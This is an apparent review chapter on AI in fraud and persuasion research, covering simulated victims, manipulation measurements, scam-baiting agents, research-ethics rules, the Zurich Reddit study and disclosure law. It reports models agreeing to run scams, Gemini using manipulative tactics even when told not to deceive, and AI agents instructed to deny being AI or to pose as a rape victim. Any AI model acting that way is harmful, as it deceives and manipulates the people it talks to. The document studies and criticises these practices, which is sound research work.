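Simulated victims can also comply for reasons that no person would have. Squire found that Meta's Muse model, when playing the seller, sometimes dropped the role and warned the buyer about scams. Muse also played the buyer, and in 35 conversations the buyer reasoned that such warnings might be a prompt injection (text planted to take control of a model). In one of these conversations, the buyer ignored the warning and paid.

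Squire doesn't present the payment rates as comparable with people's, and mainly tested whether models would run a scam at all. The method suits that question better. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, while Grok 4.7 refused all 120 times. But because the same model played both seller and buyer, a low payment rate may mean either a reluctant seller or a suspicious buyer.

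### Scammer models also behave differently

Simulated targets can even distort measurements of what the scammer model does. Akbulut and colleagues used the same judge to look for manipulative tactics in Gemini's public policy conversations with real and simulated participants. The simulated participants had different levels of expertise and resistance.

| Gemini's instructions | Replies with tactics, real participants | Replies with tactics, simulated participants |
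|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation correctly showed that the instructions increased manipulation, but both of its rates were more than double those for real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. A developer that relied on the simulation would greatly overestimate how often users encounter manipulation.

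### What would justify using simulated victims?

A simulated victim doesn't have to comply as often as people do. To be useful for comparing scams, it has to rank them in the same order. Suppose researchers test five scenarios on people and on two simulators:

| Scenario | People | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel notice | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Bank warning | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| Tax refund | 15% | 60% | 25% |
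| Job offer | 20% | 75% | 8% |
| Family emergency | 25% | 90% | 10% |
| **Average** | **15%** | **64%** | **15%** |

Simulator B has the right average but puts the scenarios in nearly the wrong order (rank correlation −0.6). Simulator A's rates are far too high, but it ranks the scenarios in exactly the right order, so researchers could use it to choose which ones to test on people. They would also need to check that it correctly ranks generators by persuasiveness, because a simulator that ranks scenarios correctly might not do the same for generators.

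The check has to use scenarios and generators that weren't used to build the simulator. Researchers can adjust a simulated victim's instructions until it reproduces results they already have, without showing that it can predict new ones. The human ranking is also uncertain. With 200 people per scenario, the bank warning would appear more effective than the tax refund about 6% of the time. A good benchmark is how closely a second group of people would reproduce the first group's ranking.

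No published study seems to have run this check for fraud. The closest evidence is about persuasion, and it isn't encouraging. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared six persuaders on 27 debating topics. Five were language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the sixth just repeated a sentence saying that the claim was true, or that it was false. This repetition came second against an ordinary simulated target, first against a target that also had information about how beliefs on the topic are connected, and last against a target that used a formula to update a set of linked beliefs.

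Bare repetition probably doesn't persuade people better than most leading models, but this study can't show which ranking is right because its human participants talked only to GPT-5. It does show that the ranking depends on the simulator. The formula-based target scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 65 for the ordinary one, but another language model gave those scores. The two targets' final beliefs differed from real people's by almost the same amount on average (0.143 and 0.145).

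*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. The models played the original poster and judged 3,016 successful replies and 3,016 unsuccessful ones. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and their agreement with the real posters was low (kappa 0.08 to 0.18). The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%.

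The models agreed with each other more than with people, so averaging several of them wouldn't remove the errors they share. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If this carries over to fraud, tests on simulated victims would underestimate how well a fake family emergency persuades people compared with a fake official.

Some simulators do better on particular behaviours. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after a chatbot challenged their position and 8.2% after it agreed with them. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude responded much more like real users, so researchers have to check each simulator separately.

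### Personality and age profiles

Giving each simulated victim a profile, as *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) does with personality traits, makes the victims more varied, but not necessarily in the way people vary. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulations, describes a study that compared 3,200 people from 16 identity groups with models told to adopt those identities. The study found that models can misrepresent groups and make their members seem too alike.

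No published study seems to have tested whether a model told to be 80 years old falls for the same scams as real 80-year-olds. The model might just reproduce the stereotype that older people are easy to deceive, and complaint data don't support that stereotype.

Giving people and models the same tasks would help show whether simulated victims can stand in for people. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted MakeMePay for people as one of three persuasion tasks shared among 274 participants. The odds that people paid the con artist were 85% lower than the odds that they donated to Save the Children in a similar chat. The money was presumably imaginary, since participants could offer up to $100 but earned $12 an hour. Researchers could run the same tasks with simulated participants and compare the results, although three tasks are too few to validate a ranking.

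### When the victim is a model and the scammer is real

Researchers can check whether test scenarios are realistic by having a model pose as a victim to real scammers.

Spokoyny and colleagues ran their system, Chatterbox, for seven weeks in the summer of 2025. It created personas on two social networks and waited for scammers to write to them. A total of 4,725 accounts wrote, and the system conversed with 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days.

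| Tactic | Yuan and colleagues' simulated scammers (Chinese, English) | Chatterbox's real scammers |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport or liking | 17%, 20% | 96% |
| Creating urgency | 51%, 78% | 7% |
| Moving to another channel | 81%, 84% | 63% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of scams. Chatterbox avoided fraud that makes an urgent demand straight away, and only one of Yuan and colleagues' ten categories was romance. Still, the comparison suggests that tests of slow, trust-building scams shouldn't rely on urgency and need more than ten turns. In Chatterbox's conversations, cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts typically appeared only after at least 70 messages.

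Gressel and colleagues' week of chat looks more realistic by this standard. They made their request on day seven, and a scammer in one Chatterbox conversation made a similar request on day 12, pressing the victim to install a trading app.

Email scammers behaved differently in *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025), which analysed five months of data from a system that wrote to known scam addresses, with people approving every message. Scammers replied in 48.7% of 2,638 attempts, and about 32% (presumably of those who replied) disclosed information such as bank account details. Only 14 of the 18,797 messages had attachments, whereas scammers sent photos, audio or video in 22% of Chatterbox's conversations. Text alone may therefore be enough for a realistic test of email scams, but not of romance scams.

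These records have biases of their own. Scammers adapt to their targets, and Chatterbox's simulated victims had instructions to seem lonely and trusting, so a more sceptical victim might have met different tactics. Scammers also tested whether victims were real, asking for a selfie in 20% of conversations, and may have dropped those who seemed artificial. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. About half of the email addresses that never replied to Siadati and colleagues' system were already inactive when it wrote to them.

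## What may researchers do to participants?

People respond differently to a scam when they know it is a test. In the ViKing experiment, for example, volunteers who had heard stronger warnings gave the AI caller protected information much less often. If researchers explain everything in advance, they therefore measure how people handle a scam they expect. But researchers who explain nothing may frighten people about their pensions, or get them to confide in an invented friend, for a purpose they never agreed to.

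### What the rules allow

US federal rules on research with people normally require informed consent. Under the June 2026 text in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, an institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves a study, can waive consent or let researchers leave out some of the usual information. It must first find that:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk
- the researchers couldn't practicably do it with ordinary consent
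- if the study uses information that identifies people, anonymous information wouldn't practicably do
- the change won't harm participants' rights or welfare
- participants will get more information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. Sending participants a fake parcel notice seems to meet this standard, because most people get scam messages anyway. That argument is much less convincing for a study in which a fictitious person befriends participants for a week.

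A board that alters consent rather than waiving it must still make sure people get the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Many people would want to know that the researchers planned to trick them. A full waiver avoids this problem, even though people then learn nothing in advance.

The rules also exempt some brief, harmless experiments from most requirements. If such an experiment involves deception, participants must agree beforehand to be unaware of its purpose or misled about it. Few staged scams would qualify, because the exemption applies only if researchers have no reason to think participants will find the experience embarrassing. But advance agreement is useful in other studies. Volunteers could agree to receive a misleading message sometime in the next six months, and researchers could vary the delay at random to see how long the agreement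 keeps people on guard.

These rules cover only research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. A company that tests its own chatbot may fall outside them.

Under standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. A task force is revising the code and was still discussing a draft in August 2026, according to the programme in APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

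Debriefing, the explanation participants get afterwards, also has to correct misconceptions and reduce any harm. People who learn that a letter about their pension was fake may distrust the next real one, so they need to know how to check whether a letter is real.

Letting people withdraw their data can bias the result, because those who fell for the scam have more reason to withdraw. Suppose 40 of 200 people comply and 10 of the 40 then delete their data. The measured compliance rate falls from 20% to 15.8%. Researchers should report how many people withdrew, so that readers can work out the possible range of the original rate, which here is 15% (if none of the 10 had complied) to 20% (if all had).

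### Four studies compared

| Study | What participants had agreed to | What they didn't know | Debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* | Annual tests in a study of ageing | The agency was fake | A discussion and a talk on fraud, unfinished when the results came out |
| Heiding and Lermen | A "behavioral study on emails" | The emails were phishing | A web page for people who clicked |
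| Gressel and colleagues | A study of online relationships, with some details held back | One partner was an AI | Straight after the study, with the option to delete data |
| Akbulut and colleagues (finance task) | Trying out an investment platform | The funds were invented and the chatbot had a hidden goal | A video, a text and a compulsory quiz |

The Rush researchers said they did not seek further consent because the experiment involved deception, and their review board agreed. But the participants' written consent to the long-running study and its memory tests was not consent to be deceived.

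The delay in debriefing is harder to defend. The experiment ended in December 2021, and *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* describes the debriefing as still in process in September 2023. In a group with an average age of nearly 86, some people had probably died by then without learning that the agency was fake. The pandemic was a good reason to postpone a gathering, but the researchers had already mailed each participant two letters and could have explained the deception in another.

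The 82 participants with dementia needed particular care, because the US rules require additional safeguards for people with impaired decision-making capacity. Nineteen of them spoke to the agent and 15 converted. Excluding everyone with dementia would have changed the main result only slightly, from 16.4% to 16.2% (91 of the other 562 participants converted). But the researchers would not have learned how people with dementia, whom fraudsters also target, respond.

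Heiding and Lermen told their older volunteers much more. The volunteers gave informed consent, and the 12 who clicked learned the truth at once. The paper describes no debriefing for the other 96, some of whom may still think the offers were real. Prompt debriefing can distort the measurement, because someone who had just clicked could easily warn a friend in the same community or club. But the emails went out over only a few days, so the researchers could have debriefed everyone soon after the last one.

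The board that approved the week-long chat study gave reasons similar to the American conditions. It accepted that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, that disclosure would have ruined the study, and that no alternative without deception was feasible. Gressel and colleagues also ended the chats after seven days to limit participants' attachment.

Some people still became attached within seven days. One participant called the AI's company "almost addictive". Another suspected that their partner was an AI and asked, but believed its story about typing between work projects. After the reveal, they wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The agent had instructions to deny being an AI, which goes further than withholding information. Someone who asks this is trying to find out what they have agreed to, and a false answer takes away their chance to leave.

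Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in such an experiment isn't defensible, so they invented the funds, charities and health supplements. An internal committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the study. Akbulut and colleagues' debriefing was the only one of the four that included a test of whether people had understood it.

A quiz may not be enough to undo the effects of the policy experiments. The policies were real, unlike the charities, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to check what they read. A debriefing can correct a false belief about an invented charity by telling people that it doesn't exist. A change of opinion about a real farm subsidy is harder to undo, so people who heard one side should also get the arguments for the other.

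### When nobody has read the text in advance

An ethics board can read a fixed script before approving a study, but not the replies a model will write during it. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, about 6,700 people chatted with the model for at least five turns each, producing more than 33,000 replies. If researchers read 1,000 trial replies and found no threats, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 100 threatening replies in a study of that size.

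Careful instructions don't remove the risk. The same chatbot sometimes used manipulative tactics even when instructed not to deceive anyone. A model can also reply more intimately than the researchers planned when a participant confides in it.

A board can approve the generator and its limits: the model version, the instructions, the permitted topics and requests, and the rules for stopping. Under the US rules in eCFR, researchers need approval before changing an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard, so they shouldn't switch models or rewrite the instructions partway through without it. Boards may also observe a study or have someone else observe it, and could use that power to read the first 20 transcripts before allowing the rest to go ahead.

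The request is the easiest part of a simulated scam to control. Researchers can write it themselves and have the software insert it word for word, so that the model never generates it. They can also forbid threats of arrest, stories about a relative in danger, and requests for real passwords or money.

Text chats also leave time to check each message. Gressel and colleagues' agent often waited minutes before replying, to seem human, and a person or a second program could use such a pause to block a bad reply. A pause that long would end a phone call, so live voice studies have to rely on stricter limits and someone listening in who can end the call.

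Ready-made filters are not enough on their own. Gressel and colleagues tested three on 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues, each covering a week. One filter flagged only 2% of the dialogues, though it had caught 97.6% of fake tax scams. Another flagged 18.8%, the most of the three, but every flag was a mistake, including one that treated a friendly joke as harassment. Such filters look for threats and abuse, so they can miss the danger in a long chat, which may be too much warmth.

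The same study shows what live monitoring can involve:

- **Screening:** the researchers checked people for severe distress before they enrolled.
- **Alerts:** software searched messages in both directions for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm.
- **Review:** an assistant read the chats twice a day.
- **Moderate risk:** staff would pause both chats, phone the participant the same day and offer withdrawal.
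- **High risk:** staff would end the session at once and refer the person to counselling.

The staff rehearsed a high-risk case before the study began. They recorded no distress events during the study, but 32 people are too few to show that such events are rare. Staff reviewed messages twice a day, so a message that triggered no alert could go unread for about 12 hours.

These measures protected people during the week of chat, but participants lose a friend at the debriefing. A phone call one or two weeks later would show whether anyone was still upset and give people who felt ashamed another chance to talk. That chance matters most for anyone who has recently lost money to a real fraud. Researchers can ask about recent losses during recruitment, mixing the question with others to avoid revealing the study's purpose, and then exclude people who report a loss or assign someone to look after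 them.

Long chats also collect far more private information than the study needs. Tu and colleagues' phone system recorded only whether people entered digits, not which ones. A chat study can likewise record that someone shared a secret and delete the secret itself. Gressel and colleagues' agent ran on commercial models, so what participants confided to it passed through the providers' systems, and participants who thought they were writing to a person couldn't have known that. Running a downloadable model on the university's own computers would avoid this.

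### The Zurich experiment

In 2025, a study of AI persuasion caused a scandal because its participants had not consented to it. Researchers from the University of Zurich had used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and neither its users nor its moderators knew about the experiment.

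The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that its importance to society justified breaking the rules. They also said they had reviewed every comment by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

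The Decoder counts 1,783 comments over four months, or about 15 a day, which is few enough to read them all. The manual review still let through the invented rape victim. Checking every generated message helps only if the reviewers have written down beforehand what they will reject, and that list should include false claims to have survived a rape.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University objected that it had damaged the forum, since people may stop debating there if they suspect they are arguing with bots. The forum's ban on AI comments gave users a reason to expect that they were talking to people, and the researchers knowingly broke it. Some readers of the Retraction Watch article argued that Reddit was already full of bots and that the users'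 trust was misplaced.

The US conditions don't apply in Switzerland, but they help to show what went wrong. The claim that the study was impracticable without secrecy from the users is plausible, but the case for secrecy from the moderators is weaker. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. A downloaded copy can't show whether a live user would change their mind, but the largest experiments on political persuasion did measure this, with paid volunteers. Recruiting volunteers might have made the study less realistic. The moderators might also have refused, but that possibility isn't a reason not to ask them.

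The ethics review didn't protect participants. Swissinfo reports that the university's committee advised the researchers to inform participants "as much as possible" and to follow Reddit's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without a new review. The university says the lead researcher had left before the study started, so responsibility lies with the researchers.

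The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the university told 404 Media that the results would stay unpublished (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). By then the researchers had offered the forum a full apology, which is quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The experiment burdened the users without giving science a properly reviewed result.

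### How much to publish

Fraudsters could use a deceptive script that researchers have shown to work. Under the rules in eCFR, US ethics boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, which would seem to include their use by fraudsters. The decision about how to handle this risk therefore falls to the researchers and to the journals and conferences that publish their work.

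Gressel and colleagues withhold the agent's code and instructions, the interview transcripts and the scam playbook, but consider requests for the code from verified researchers. They told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about their findings in August 2025, a year before the conference. They also publish the artificial dialogues they used to test the filters, which imitate the tactics in the playbook. These dialogues help people build better filters, but fraudsters could also use them as examples. Heiding and Lermen are more open, printing a complete prompt with the email it produced and planning to release their code and data for testing models' safeguards.

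Withholding research materials probably does little to stop organised criminals. All 34 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Withholding materials may do more to stop an amateur without a playbook. The risk also depends on the material. Akbulut and colleagues publish the cards and arguments from their experiments. A card about an invented fund is of little use to a fraudster, but instructions that researchers have refined until most people comply would be very useful.

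Other researchers can check many claims without the scam script if they have the scoring rule, the number of people at each step, and one row of anonymous data per participant. None of this helps anyone commit fraud. Repeating an experiment requires the full instructions, which a university or archive could hold and release to researchers with ethics approval. Keeping scripts private also protects the test, because participants may recognise a scam they have read about.

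Deleting something after publication seldom works. When the Zurich researchers' preliminary findings went offline, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had already downloaded.

### Does an AI have to say that it is one?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, including some that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only to uses that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A test with a harmless app or an invented fund should cause much less harm than that.

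Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. A covert chat study hides the AI from participants, but Article 2 exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An agent that a university builds for one experiment probably qualifies. It is less certain that the exemption covers a study using an unmodified commercial chatbot, because a researcher's use doesn't turn the chatbot into a research system. Studies that use commercial voice cloning face the same uncertainty, since Article 50 also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. The exemption doesn't replace ethics approval or data protection law.

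A California law in force since 2019 forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It would not normally cover a staged scam that takes no money, but it might cover a covert test of political persuasion before an election. Surprise phone calls that use AI voices are more restricted. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, which generally requires the prior consent of the person called. Researchers could ask for this consent when people join a long-running study, months before any call.

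Even where the law allows an AI to pose as a person, researchers can have it admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks. They would lose the rest of those conversations, but they would learn how many people ask and how long they take to do so.
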